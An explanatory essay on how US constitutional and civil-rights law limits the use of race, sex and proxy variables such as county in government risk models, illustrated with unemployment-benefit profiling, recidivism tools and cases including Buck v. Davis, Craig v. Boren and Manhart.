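# Legal limits on race, sex and proxy variables in the risk models of US government agencies

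## How agencies use risk models, and which laws bind them

Public agencies in the United States often have to act on guesses about people. Parole boards guess who will commit another crime, unemployment offices guess who will run out of benefits before finding work, tax authorities guess who has underpaid, and public hospitals guess who will soon need urgent care. Many agencies now base these guesses on a risk model, a formula that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely an event is.

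American law limits how government may use certain traits, above all race and sex, when it decides how to treat people. Lawyers call these traits protected characteristics. The limits come from the Constitution and a few civil rights statutes, which differ in whom they bind and what they forbid. How these laws affect a risk model depends a good deal on how an agency builds the model and uses its results.

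### From old records to a decision

Unemployment insurance is a useful example because the rules for the scores and some of the models are public. A state pays workers who lose their jobs a weekly benefit for a limited time, up to 26 weeks in most states. In 1993 Congress required states, as a condition of federal grants, to identify new claimants who were likely to exhaust their benefits (use up every week of them) and send them to job-search help. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Requirements for the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services System* (1994), a letter to state unemployment offices, explained how. States first exclude some claimants, such as workers whose old employer expects to call them back and workers who find jobs only through a union hiring hall. For the rest, a state may use a checklist of yes-or-no questions or a statistical model. The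 department encouraged the model, which is more precise and can rank people. In 2006, 45 of 53 states and territories used one, according to *Unemployment Insurance* (2007), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

An agency builds a model from old claims, so it already knows how each one ended. The Washington Employment Security Department's *Worker profiling and reemployment services* describes a model built from claims over a two-year period. The model's outcome, meaning the event it predicts, is whether a person exhausted benefits. Its predictors, the facts used to predict that outcome, are education, county of residence, main occupation, industry, the statewide unemployment rate, the quarter of the year, the weekly benefit amount and the number of weeks available. A statistical procedure called logistic regression gives each predictor a weight,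 choosing the weights that make the actual results most probable.

For a new claimant, the office multiplies each predictor by its weight, adds up the products and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In an example with invented weights, a constant of −0.85 on its own gives a claimant a 30% chance of exhausting benefits. Having last worked in a shrinking industry adds 0.60 and raises the chance to 44%. Living in a particular county adds 0.30 and raises it to 51%, which is the claimant's score.

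States with a model can rank claimants by score and work down the list. They need some way to choose because places are limited. *Selecting Claimants and Meeting Attendance* (Epstein, Klerman and colleagues, 2022) estimates that roughly 2.8 million people were eligible in 2019 and that states scheduled 1.2 million of them for a meeting. A state can instead set a fixed cut-off, as Washington does for a separate program that supports claimants who want to work for themselves. If 15% of last year's claimants exhausted their benefits, the cut-off is the lowest score in the top 15% of last year's scores, and the office tells new claimants who reach it that they may qualify.

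Claimants selected for the job-search program receive help but also risk losing benefits. *Assessing the Performance of Targeted Workforce Interventions* (Tucker 2026) reports that in Alabama, an outside vendor runs the state's model every Friday morning, letters go out the same day, and claimants who miss the interview often lose benefits. It is therefore unclear whether a group is harmed or helped when the model scores it too high.

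The choice of outcome also matters. Most states predict whether a person will use up the benefit. Kentucky predicted how much of it a person would use, on a scale from 1 to 20, which distinguishes someone who nearly ran out from someone who found work in a week. Neither method predicts who will gain from the help. Epstein and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that, except in Indiana, the program did not shorten unemployment more for high scorers than for low scorers.

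Courts and prisons follow the same steps, but the stakes are higher. Their recidivism tools estimate whether a person will reoffend. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the predictors include criminal history and age at first offense, and that officials consult the scores in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. Reoffending is harder to measure than the exhaustion of unemployment benefits, which a benefit office can determine from its own payments. Prison systems rely on arrests and convictions, which depend partly on where police look for crime.

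Any of these models will be wrong about some people. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in a group; about 35% of all unemployment claimants exhausted their benefits in 2006, for example. A false positive is a person the model flags but for whom the outcome does not occur, such as a prisoner labelled high-risk who would not have reoffended. A false negative is a person the model does not flag but for whom the outcome does occur. Washington sets its cut-off so that as many people fall above it as exhausted their benefits. In the year used to set the cut-off, the numbers of false positives and false negatives are therefore equal.

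A model is calibrated if people with the same score have the same rate of the outcome, whatever their group. For example, of 1,000 Black claimants who score 40%, about 400 exhaust their benefits, and the same is true of 1,000 white claimants with that score. If people who score 40% instead have the outcome at a rate of 30% in one group and 50% in another, statisticians call this differential prediction.

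### Where race or sex can enter

Analysts may use data on race or sex while building a model even if the finished model does not take them as inputs. They might fit the weights with race in the data and then remove it, or choose between two candidate models by comparing how each scores Black and white claimants. Using race in these ways is race-aware design. A model is race-blind if it does not take race as an input, even if its design was race-aware.

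Race or sex enters a risk model most visibly when an agency scores a person. It is then one more weighted predictor, and two people who match in every other recorded respect get different scores. The Labor Department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 41-94*, which the department's register still lists as active, bars states' unemployment profiling systems from using age, race, ethnic group, sex, color, national origin, disability, religion, political affiliation or citizenship. State rules can repeat the point in positive form, as the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Statistical modeling process* does when it assigns weights to "nondiscriminatory variables." For recidivism tools, by contrast, Nguyen and colleagues found state regulations that list sex among the factors a tool may use.

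The legal basis for the Labor Department's ban is less clear than its wording. The letter cites the Secretary of Labor's power to add requirements to the program, but GAO reported in 2007 that the department had concluded that using such traits violated federal law. A later Secretary could lift the ban if it is only program policy, but doing so would change little if federal law already prohibits using these traits.

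An agency that wants to check a running model's results by group needs the data that it kept out of the score. In *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 46-89* (1989), the U.S. Department of Labor reminded state offices of their duty to collect the race, ethnicity, age, sex and disability status of claimants for civil rights reviews. Five years later, the department barred those traits from the profiling system. The two letters are consistent because the first concerns audit data and the second concerns the selection of claimants. Alabama takes a similar approach. Tucker used age and gender to match participants with comparable non-participants when judging whether the program worked.

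### Which law binds which body

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws." This rule also applies to cities and counties (Kelso and Kelso, *The Equal Protection Clause*), but the amendment's text does not extend it to the federal government. In *Bolling v. Sharpe* (1954), a case about segregated schools in Washington, D.C., the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process also bars federal discrimination. Chief Justice Earl Warren thought it illogical to let the national government discriminate where the states could not. A county jail, a state parole board and the federal Bureau of Prisons therefore face broadly the same constitutional rule.

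Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. Back and Cole (2022), in *Federal Financial Assistance and Civil Rights Requirements*, stress that such laws operate by consent, since an organization accepts the duty when it accepts the funds. Federal agencies are not funding recipients, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defining Title VI*, part of its legal manual, states that "Title VI does not apply to the federal government." A risk score can therefore violate Title VI if a state prison system that receives federal money uses it, but not if a federal prison does.

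Title VI can apply to a state or local agency's risk model even if federal money pays for neither the model nor the office that uses it. If a state receives a grant for a single prison, Title VI covers its whole corrections department, though not the whole state government. The Justice Department also describes a Pennsylvania case under a parallel disability statute, in which a county probation department took no federal funds but a family-support office in the same judicial district did. A federal appeals court treated the entire district as the funded program. Most recidivism tools come from private firms, but an agency that buys one must still comply, because a recipient of federal funds is responsible for what its contractors do on its behalf.

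Title VI generally does not cover employment, but Title VII of the same act does. It binds an agency as an employer, for example when a police department scores job applicants. *Questions & Answers*, a companion to the 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests, listed public employers alongside private ones.

| Law | Whom it binds | Traits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteenth Amendment | States, counties, cities | Any classification, with stricter tests for race and sex | A state parole board's score |
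| Fifth Amendment | The federal government | The same | A federal prison's score |
| Title VI | Funding recipients | Race, color, national origin | A state unemployment office's score |
| Title IX | Education programs with federal funds | Sex | A state university's dropout-risk score |
| Title VII | Employers, public and private | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | A city's hiring test |
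| Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | Health programs with federal funds or under a federal executive agency | Race, color, national origin, sex, age, disability | A public hospital's urgent-care score |

Title VI does not prohibit sex discrimination, so when a state prison uses sex as a predictor in its risk score, the main federal limit is usually the Constitution.

Under the Constitution, a government that classifies people by race must meet strict scrutiny, which means showing a compelling interest and means narrowly tailored to it. A government that classifies by sex must meet intermediate scrutiny, which means showing that the use of sex is substantially related to an important objective. The Congressional Research Service's *Equal Protection and Race- or Sex-Conscious Government Action* (2024) sets out both tests. Most other classifications, including those by county or occupation,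 face only rational basis review, which requires a rational link to a legitimate aim. Courts seldom strike down a classification under that standard.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, which the law counts as intentional discrimination. A model that uses race as a predictor is a clear example. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one group more than others, whatever the intent behind it. Under Title VII, a hiring test that screens out far more Black than white applicants can be unlawful on this basis. The employer may defend the test as a business necessity, and the applicants may respond that another method would have worked as well with less harm.

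In *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) conclude that the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause has no counterpart to disparate impact, so a challenger must prove a discriminatory purpose. Nguyen and colleagues read the cases more favorably to challengers. They cite *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the Supreme Court called disproportionate impact "not irrelevant" but also "not the sole touchstone" of discrimination. The two readings are close, because an unequal effect can help to prove a discriminatory purpose but is not a violation by itself.

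County of residence, one of Washington's predictors, shows why the distinction is hard to apply to a model. It has a legitimate use, since jobs are scarcer in some counties than in others. But Americans of different races are not spread evenly across the country. Barocas and colleagues trace part of this pattern to zoning, to redlining (limiting credit in certain neighborhoods) and to covenants that forbade sales to non-white buyers. County is therefore a proxy variable for race, meaning a predictor that is not a protected characteristic but carries information about one.

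Suppose that Black claimants in some state take longer to find work, wherever they live, because employers turn them away. A race-blind model will assign some of this delay to the counties where many Black claimants live, and that part of a county's weight is a proxy effect. In the invented example, perhaps 0.20 of the county's 0.30 reflects scarce jobs and the other 0.10 reflects race. The model adds that 0.10 to the score of every resident, white or Black.

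The Labor Department's letter requires a state to keep race out of its profiling system and also to avoid discriminatory results. The state can meet the first requirement by deleting a column of data. The second is harder, because without race data the state cannot tell how much of the county's weight is a proxy effect. If it drops county, it loses real information about jobs, and some of the racial difference may shift to education, occupation and industry. If it keeps county and uses race data to remove the 0.10, it has changed people's scores using race, which it was required to leave out, and a claimant who loses a place as a result can allege disparate treatment.

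## When race is itself a predictor

An agency could estimate how much of a county's weight reflects race by adding race to the model as a predictor. In the invented example, the claimant's total of 0.05 meant a 51% chance of exhausting benefits. Suppose the state's analysts find that Black claimants exhaust their benefits more often than white claimants with the same industry and county, and the new model adds 0.20 for a Black claimant and leaves the other weights unchanged. A Black claimant with that record now scores 56%, while a white claimant with the same record still scores 51%. If the office has places only for claimants who score above 55%, only the Black claimant gets a letter.

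Either claimant might sue. The white claimant lost a place in the job-search program, and the Black claimant may lose benefits for missing an interview that the office never asked the white claimant to attend. In both suits the judge would apply strict scrutiny, and the state would bear the burden of proof.

### Does the score classify people by race?

Strict scrutiny applies even though race is only one of nine predictors and has a small weight. *Equal Protection* (2023), a short Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, explains that strict scrutiny applies if race is a determinative factor in who gets a benefit, even when nonracial factors also play a part. Here, the 0.20 weight determines the outcome for every Black claimant who would otherwise have scored between 50% and 55%.

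Harvard made a similar argument about its admissions. Its officers weighed race together with grades, recommendations and activities, but race tipped the decision for a significant percentage of the Black and Hispanic applicants they admitted. In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down Harvard's system and a similar one at the University of North Carolina.

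A challenger must show that race was the government's predominant consideration only in disputes over election districts. In other cases, any use of race in government decisions generally triggers strict scrutiny, Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026).

Strict scrutiny applies whether the race weight helps or harms a minority group. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Court applied it to a city that set aside part of its contracting for minority-owned firms, and in *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995) it held federal programs to the same test. This simplifies the case for unemployment profiling, because nobody has to decide whether the letter is a benefit or a burden.

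Strict scrutiny does not apply to a racial classification that confers no benefit or burden, and the Congressional Research Service notes that collecting racial data rarely raises a constitutional problem. A state's research office could therefore fit a model that includes race and study the results without triggering strict scrutiny, if it never used the model to select anyone.

### Is accuracy a compelling interest?

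*Callais* began with a Louisiana congressional map that had one majority-Black district out of six. After a federal judge found that the map probably violated the Voting Rights Act, the state drew a second majority-Black district, and other voters sued. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. According to the syllabus, a summary prepared by a court official, the Court's precedents had identified "only two compelling interests" that can satisfy strict scrutiny. These are "avoiding imminent and serious risks to human safety in prisons" and remedying specific, identified instances of discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. The Court then added compliance with the Voting Rights Act to what it called a "very short list," but only after reading the Act to impose liability where the evidence strongly suggests intentional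 discrimination.

Accurate prediction is not on the Court's list of compelling interests. The list describes past cases, and in principle it could grow. When the Court first counted two interests, in the Harvard case, it began with the words "Outside the circumstances of these cases," according to the excerpt in *American Constitutionalism*, a collection of edited opinions. The Court added this qualification because it had accepted student diversity as a compelling interest twenty years earlier.

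An agency asking the Supreme Court to accept accuracy as a justification for using race would have one advantage over Harvard. The justices objected that courts could not measure aims such as training future leaders, but a state can measure how many more claimants its model identifies correctly when it uses race. The rest of the Court's reasoning is much less favorable to the agency. The majority said that race may never operate as a "negative" or as a stereotype. When places are limited, points for one group count against everyone else, and in a parole risk score they count against the people who receive them. The majority also required a logical end point, which a predictive weight lacks because the agency would want to keep it for as long as the groups' rates differed.

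The stereotype objection is more open to dispute. The Court objected that admissions officers assumed students of one race think alike. Using a weight of 0.20 assumes only that two rates differ, which may be true. Like every other predictor, including the weight for a shrinking industry, it applies a group's average to a person who may be nothing like that average. So the state can fairly say that race works the same way in the formula as industry does.

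But the Constitution treats race and industry differently. A classification by industry faces only rational basis review, which a true statistical association easily satisfies. For race, the Court starts from the view that distinctions based on ancestry are "odious to a free people." If a true association were enough to justify them, strict scrutiny would only test whether the agency's statistics were correct. Agencies could use race wherever past discrimination had left a measurable gap between groups, and their justification would be strongest where the gap was widest.

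### What the Supreme Court held in *Buck v. Davis*

The closest the Court has come to considering race as a predictor was in a death penalty case. Duane Buck killed two people in Texas in 1995, and under state law the jury could sentence him to death only if it found that he was likely to commit violent crimes in the future. His own lawyer called Walter Quijano, a psychologist appointed by the trial judge. Quijano thought that Buck was unlikely to be dangerous, because his violence had arisen in relationships with women and he would not form any in prison. But Quijano's report also listed seven "statistical factors," the fourth of which was "Race. Black: Increased probability." On cross-examination, the prosecutor had Quijano confirm that he considered race a factor. The jurors asked for the psychologists' reports while they deliberated, and then sentenced Buck to death.

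In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled six to two for Buck under the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees a defendant effective legal help. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that no competent defense lawyer would present evidence that his client's race made him dangerous, and that there was a reasonable probability that at least one juror would have decided differently without that evidence. The Court also held that the lower court should have reopened the case. Roberts also remarked in passing that it would be "patently unconstitutional" for a state to argue that a defendant is likely to be dangerous because of his race.

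That remark explains why the lawyer's choice was indefensible, but the Court did not decide an equal protection claim, and the case did not involve a risk tool. An agency would still be taking a legal risk if it relied on those distinctions. Texas had already conceded, in the case of another prisoner, Victor Hugo Saldano, that letting a jury weigh race violated his constitutional rights. It had also agreed to new sentencing for five more people whose juries had heard similar testimony from Quijano.

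Quijano's statistics were weak. He cited the over-representation of Black people among violent offenders. This implies a higher rate of violent offending for the group as a whole, but it does not show whether race improves the prediction once the defendant's age and past crimes, which were also on the list, are taken into account. A proper regression could have tested that, but the Court would have objected even if the regression had shown that race did improve the prediction. Roberts wrote that the law punishes people for what they do, not who they are. He called the testimony "hard statistical evidence" and considered it more damaging for that reason, because it gave jurors something that seemed solid to rely on in an otherwise speculative inquiry.

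### Could a race weight be narrowly tailored?

A parole board would do better to say that its interest is preventing violent crime. Judges might well accept that interest as compelling, and would then consider whether the board needs to use race to serve it.

Courts consider whether race-neutral methods would work, how flexible the measure is, how long it lasts and how much it burdens other people. The Congressional Research Service traces these factors to *United States v. Paradise* (1987). The first factor is already a problem for the board. If age, criminal record and work history provide most of the information, race is not necessary. If race still improves the predictions a good deal, it is probably a proxy for something the board has not recorded, such as joblessness or the way police patrol a neighborhood, and a judge will want to know why the board did not measure that instead.

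A model is also about as inflexible as a measure can be, because it adds the same number for every person in the category. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions formula that automatically gave applicants from certain minority groups 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed a place. At the time, the Court still allowed universities to consider race in a more individual way. Even now, an admissions officer may consider an applicant's own account of how race affected his or her life if the account bears on character or ability, which a logistic regression cannot do.

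Courts have also objected to the racial categories themselves. The Supreme Court called Harvard's "Asian" category overbroad because it combined South and East Asians, and its "Hispanic" category arbitrary or undefined. Harvard had no category for Middle Eastern applicants. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Texas judge in a 2024 farm relief case objected that the program distinguished arbitrarily between Afghan and Pakistani ethnicity. An agency's race data usually comes from a form with categories like Harvard's, and the model estimates one weight for everyone who ticked the same box. More detailed categories would answer the objection about breadth, but they would leave fewer people in each group and so make each weight less reliable.

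### Exceptions, and whether a score can use them

Police may look for a Black suspect when a witness says that the attacker was Black. Courts have generally not treated this as a racial classification, because the officers are acting on a report about one person rather than a belief about a group. In *Brown v. City of Oneonta* (2000), a federal appeals court accepted this reasoning even though police in a small New York town had questioned more than two hundred people after an elderly woman described her attacker as a young Black man. The people whom the police stopped must have seen little difference between a description and a profile. But the reasoning does not extend to a risk model, which has no witness's description to act on and can use race only as a group rate.

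The prison safety exception is narrow. It comes from *Johnson v. California* (2005), in which the state had temporarily segregated inmates by race to prevent violence. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny to the policy, without approving it, and later gave a race riot as an example of a danger that would qualify. A score that predicts what a prisoner will do in the years after release does not address an imminent danger inside the prison.

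Remedies for past violations have produced far more litigation. In *Callais* the Supreme Court restated the conditions for these remedies, which go back to *Croson*. The government must identify the particular discrimination, determine the scope of the injury, and have a strong basis in evidence for concluding that a racial remedy is necessary. General "societal discrimination" does not count. Richmond's program failed in *Croson* partly because it included Eskimo and Aleut business owners, although the city had no record of discrimination against them in its construction industry.

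Recent federal programs have failed on similar grounds. In 2021 an appeals court halted racial priorities in a pandemic relief fund for restaurants, finding "little evidence" of past discrimination against many of the groups that the fund favored. One plaintiff's restaurant was half owned by a Hispanic woman but missed the fund's requirement of 51% ownership by women or minorities, and the judges saw no reason why the missing 1% should matter. In a 2024 case, a judge agreed that the Minority Business Development Agency had shown discrimination in federal contracting, a rare finding, but still ruled against its racial presumption because the program had run for 54 years with no foreseeable end and covered groups for which there was no such evidence.

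A score could conceivably meet the conditions. Suppose a court has found that a city's police unlawfully arrested Black residents, and the county's recidivism model was trained on those arrests. The county could point to an identified violation and estimate how much it had raised people's scores. It would still have to explain why it did not just delete those arrests, which would correct the data without putting race into the formula. The broader use of race to correct models, as with the race points in some pandemic treatment scores, has its own cases and arguments.

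### Ethnicity in immigration stops

Immigration law is the exception, because there the Supreme Court has accepted ethnicity as a predictor. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), Border Patrol officers had stopped a car because the people in it looked Mexican. The Court held that appearance alone did not justify the stop, but Justice Lewis Powell also wrote that the likelihood of a person of Mexican ancestry being an alien was "high enough to make Mexican appearance a relevant factor." SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, reports that the justices were especially swayed by government estimates that there were between 1 and 12 million unauthorized migrants and that 85% of them were Mexican.

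Those figures give the share of unauthorized migrants who were Mexican, but Powell needed to know what share of people who looked Mexican were unauthorized. Taken at face value, they imply between 850,000 and 10.2 million unauthorized Mexicans, a twelvefold range, and the likelihood he had in mind would vary just as widely.

*Brignoni-Ponce* was also a Fourth Amendment case. The justices did not apply strict scrutiny because they were deciding whether officers had enough evidence to stop someone, not whether the government may sort people by ethnicity. In the fifty years since, no one has quite reconciled the two lines of cases.

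In June 2025 federal agents in Los Angeles began sweeping car washes, bus stops and places where day laborers gather. On July 11 a district judge ordered them not to rely solely on four factors, alone or in combination: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a particular kind of place, and type of work. An appeals court agreed that these factors "describe only a broad profile," ABC News (2025) reported. On September 8, in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order during the appeal, in a single paragraph that gave no reasons.

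Of the justices who apparently voted for the suspension, only Brett Kavanaugh published an explanation. He thought the plaintiffs probably had no right to seek the order, because they could not show that agents were likely to stop them again. He also thought the government had a fair prospect of winning under the Fourth Amendment. Ethnicity alone "cannot furnish reasonable suspicion," he wrote, but officers may consider it with other facts. He cited an estimate that about 10% of people in the Los Angeles region are in the country illegally. He did not discuss equal protection. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the government should not be able to seize anyone who looks Latino, speaks Spanish and appears to have a low-wage job.

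The full Court has not said that agents may use ethnicity this way, although the government's supporters sometimes speak as if it had. In February 2026 the district judge let most of the lawsuit continue and, according to Mealey's *Government's Portrayal Of High Court Ruling In LA Patrols Case Is 'False'* (2026), rejected the government's account of the Supreme Court's decision. In October the same court issued a new injunction in *Vasquez Perdomo v. Mullin* (2026), this time relying on the Fifth Amendment as well as the Fourth. The judge wrote that the Fifth Amendment does not let federal agents choose whom to stop "just based upon their race." Matthews (2026) reports in *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* that the order covers Los Angeles and six surrounding counties but exempts ports of entry and border checkpoints. The injunction is preliminary, and the government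 has appealed.

If an immigration agency built a score for choosing whom to question and gave ethnicity a weight in it, Kavanaugh's reasoning would support the agency under the Fourth Amendment. The score would still face strict scrutiny, and the agency would have no Supreme Court decision to cite on that question.

### Two readings of equal protection

These disputes reflect two views of the Equal Protection Clause's purpose. On the color-blind reading, the clause protects each person from racial sorting by the government, whatever its motive. On the anti-subordination reading, the clause exists to prevent racial hierarchy, so a racial distinction that deepens a hierarchy is wrong and one that helps dismantle it may be allowed.

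The argument for color-blindness rests largely on distrust of officials' reasons for sorting people by race. Officials nearly always believe their reasons are good, and courts are poorly placed to tell which ones are. The Supreme Court noted in the Harvard decision that preferring some applicants necessarily disadvantages others when places are limited. A color-blind judge does not have to weigh motives or effects, because a race weight is unlawful whichever group it favors, unless the agency can fit it into one of the few recognized exceptions.

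Sotomayor, dissenting in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, began from the fact that American society "is not, and has never been, colorblind." She read *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, as requiring officials to pay attention to race in order to integrate schools. A similar argument applies to models, and it is strong. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026), Banks, Charles and colleagues describe a lender's model that picks up the effects of segregation from bank accounts and shopping habits, much as the unemployment model picked them up from county. Leaving out race does not remove those effects from the model. On this view, an agency could lower Black prisoners' risk scores to offset heavier policing, but could not raise them because of a higher rate of rearrest.

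The anti-subordination reading therefore gives a designer more freedom but also more to prove, because whether a race weight is lawful depends on which group the score burdens and by how much. This is fairly easy to establish when a high score means prison, but not when it means a letter about job-search help.

A majority of the Supreme Court now supports the color-blind reading. Banks and colleagues trace its rise through *Croson*, *Adarand* and the Harvard case, a trend they regret. They report that five weeks after *Callais* a majority of the justices referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution," which no majority had done before. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch went further in *Callais*, arguing that the Voting Rights Act does not apply to district maps at all, while Kagan, in dissent, accused the majority of "eviscerat[ing] the law," according to the Congressional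 Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026).

### What a designer can take from this

The law nearly bars public agencies from using race as an input to a risk score. An agency that does so should have evidence of a specific violation before it adopts the model, because courts generally give no weight to justifications that a legislature supplies afterward and are unlikely to be more lenient with an agency. It should also expect to explain why no alternative would have worked.

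Very few agencies have reason to use race as a predictor, which largely explains why nearly all public risk tools leave it out. Including race adds some accuracy, often to a score that already uses criminal or work history, but a court could strike down the whole tool and perhaps the decisions officials made with it. Texas had to reopen death sentences because of a few lines of testimony that linked race to future danger.

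Using race as a weight also has little support. A weight that raises Black defendants' scores violates both readings of the Equal Protection Clause, so people who disagree about affirmative action can agree to condemn it. There is a serious argument for a weight that lowers their scores, but only three justices on the present Court would accept it.

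## When sex is itself a predictor

Almost no public agency puts race into a risk score, but some include sex. Nguyen and colleagues found that rules in Pennsylvania and California list sex among the inputs to a recidivism tool, while rules in Illinois and Oregon do not. Agencies include sex to improve accuracy. Men reoffend more often than women with similar records, so a model that includes sex predicts reoffending more accurately for both.

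Suppose a parole board uses a tool that predicts rearrest. A woman with a certain record has a total of −0.85, which means a 30% chance of rearrest. For a man with the same record, the model adds 0.50, which raises his chance to 41%. If the board releases everyone below 35%, it will release her and keep him in prison. He can sue, and because the tool classifies him by sex rather than race, the judge will apply intermediate scrutiny. The state must then show that using sex is substantially related to an important objective.

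### The beer case

Intermediate scrutiny took its present form in *Craig v. Boren* (1976). Oklahoma let women buy beer with 3.2% alcohol at 18 but made men wait until 21. A young man and a beer seller challenged the law, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down, seven to two.

Oklahoma said that the law prevented drunk driving, which the Court accepted as an important objective. The state also had figures for young drivers.

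| Measure | Young men | Young women |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests for driving under the influence | 427 | 24 |
| Arrests for drunkenness | 966 | 102 |
| Share of the age group arrested for driving under the influence | 2% | 0.18% |
| Drivers in a roadside survey who had drunk in the past two hours | 16.5% | 11.4% |
| Drivers in the survey with more than 0.01% alcohol in their blood | 14.6% | 11.5% |

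The third row shows that police arrested young men for drunk driving at about eleven times the rate of young women. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, focused on the fact that police had arrested only 2% of young men for it. He called this an "unduly tenuous 'fit'" for Oklahoma's use of maleness as a proxy for drinking and driving. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed, and objected to visiting "the sins of the 2% on the 98%."

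Brennan also distrusted the arrest figures. He suspected that officers arrested reckless young men but saw young women safely home. The roadside survey gives his suspicion some support, because it measured drinking among drivers directly and found a much smaller gap between men and women. The law also did little for road safety, because it banned only the sale of the beer to young men, so a man of 19 could legally drink what his girlfriend had bought.

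Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, thought the majority should have asked whether young men drove drunk more often than young women, which they plainly did. He pointed out that police had arrested only about 1% of the whole age group, so Brennan's argument would count even more heavily against a ban on beer sales to everyone under 21, yet nobody thought such a ban unconstitutional.

Rehnquist had the better statistical argument. A predictor is useful if the outcome rate differs between the groups, even if the outcome is rare in both. But Brennan also worried that if a true difference in rates were enough, a state could set the drinking age by race. He cited surveys in which 15.2% of Black teenagers and 28.1% of American Indian teenagers were moderate-to-heavy or heavy drinkers. He also noted that the Court had already struck down sex rules supported by much stronger statistics. For example,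 husbands were far less likely than wives to depend on a spouse's income, but the government could not demand proof of dependency from husbands alone.

A parole board would have a stronger case than Oklahoma. Rearrest is common among released prisoners, so Stevens's point about the 98% has much less force. The board's tool is also based on each person's record and uses sex only to adjust the result, whereas Oklahoma treated every man under 21 alike. But Brennan's doubt about arrest data applies directly. If police are slower to arrest women for the same conduct, part of the 0.50 reflects police behavior.

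### Has the test changed since?

Two later decisions made the test harder to meet. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the state defended the men-only policy of the Virginia Military Institute, a public college, partly by arguing that its harsh training would not suit most women. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the Court that the state could not use what was true of most women to exclude those who were willing and able to do the training. She required an "exceedingly persuasive justification," a phrase that the Congressional Research Service's *West Virginia v. B.P.J.* (2026) still uses to describe the standard. The justification must also be the state's actual reason, not one that lawyers invented after the lawsuit began.

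*Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017) concerned children born abroad to unmarried parents, one American and one foreign. Under the version of the law that applied, an American mother could pass on her citizenship if she had lived in the United States for a year, but an American father needed ten years, five of them after he turned 14. The difference rested on the assumption that unmarried mothers raise their children and unmarried fathers do not. The Court held the rule unconstitutional, even though it conceded that many families did live this way, because laws built on such generalizations help to keep people in those roles.

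The most recent rulings have kept the test but applied it less strictly. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Court upheld a state ban on certain treatments for minors with gender dysphoria, reasoning that the law classified patients by age and medical use. The ruling makes it harder to show that a law classifies by sex, but it does not help an agency whose model uses sex as a predictor.

*West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026) matters more for risk models. By six votes to three on the constitutional question, the Court upheld state laws that keep transgender girls off girls' school teams. Justice Brett Kavanaugh applied intermediate scrutiny and wrote that a sex classification needs to fit its purpose only in general, so a state does not have to make exceptions for people the generalization does not describe. This would help the parole board, because a prisoner could not successfully challenge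 the tool merely by showing that he was unusually safe for a man.

Kavanaugh limited the ruling in ways that would help the prisoner. He relied on inherent physical differences between the sexes, and nobody has shown that the gap in reoffending is one of them. He contrasted sports with jobs and education, where the government often must treat people without regard to sex. He also accepted that a sex-based rule may fail if the state's reasons do not apply to "an especially large subclass" of the people the rule covers. The 98% in *Craig* seems to be such a subclass. Men who do not reoffend might be another, although the board cannot tell in advance who they are.

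Courts still reject some sex classifications. The 2021 appeals decision that halted racial priorities in a federal restaurant relief fund also rejected the fund's priority for women, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2024, a Texas judge found that a preference for women farmers was probably unconstitutional because the government justified it by discrimination in society at large.

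### The pension case

An agency that scores its own employees must follow a stricter rule. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid its retired workers a monthly pension for life. Because women live longer than men on average, their pensions cost more, and the department made female employees pay 14.84% more into the fund than men on the same salary. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the charge violated Title VII, even though the department's life tables were accurate.

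Stevens's opinion began with the wording of the statute, which forbids an employer to discriminate against any "individual" because of that individual's sex. The life tables were accurate for women as a class, but many women die younger than the average man. Those women took home less pay throughout their careers and got no compensating benefit. Nobody could identify them in advance, and the department had charged all its female employees more based on an average.

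The department argued that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would be subsidizing women's longer retirements. Stevens accepted that there would be a subsidy, but wrote that all group insurance involves subsidies and that employers routinely insure "the flabby and the fit" on the same terms without anyone calling it unjust. Title VII does not entitle a class of employees to pay only what that class costs. He also noted that life expectancy differs by race, and that no one would defend a pension plan that charged by race for that reason.

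The department could not defend the rule by showing that women's pensions cost more, because Title VII does not allow that justification. An employer may still give a man and a woman equal sums at retirement and let each buy a pension on the open market, where the seller might offer her a smaller monthly payment.

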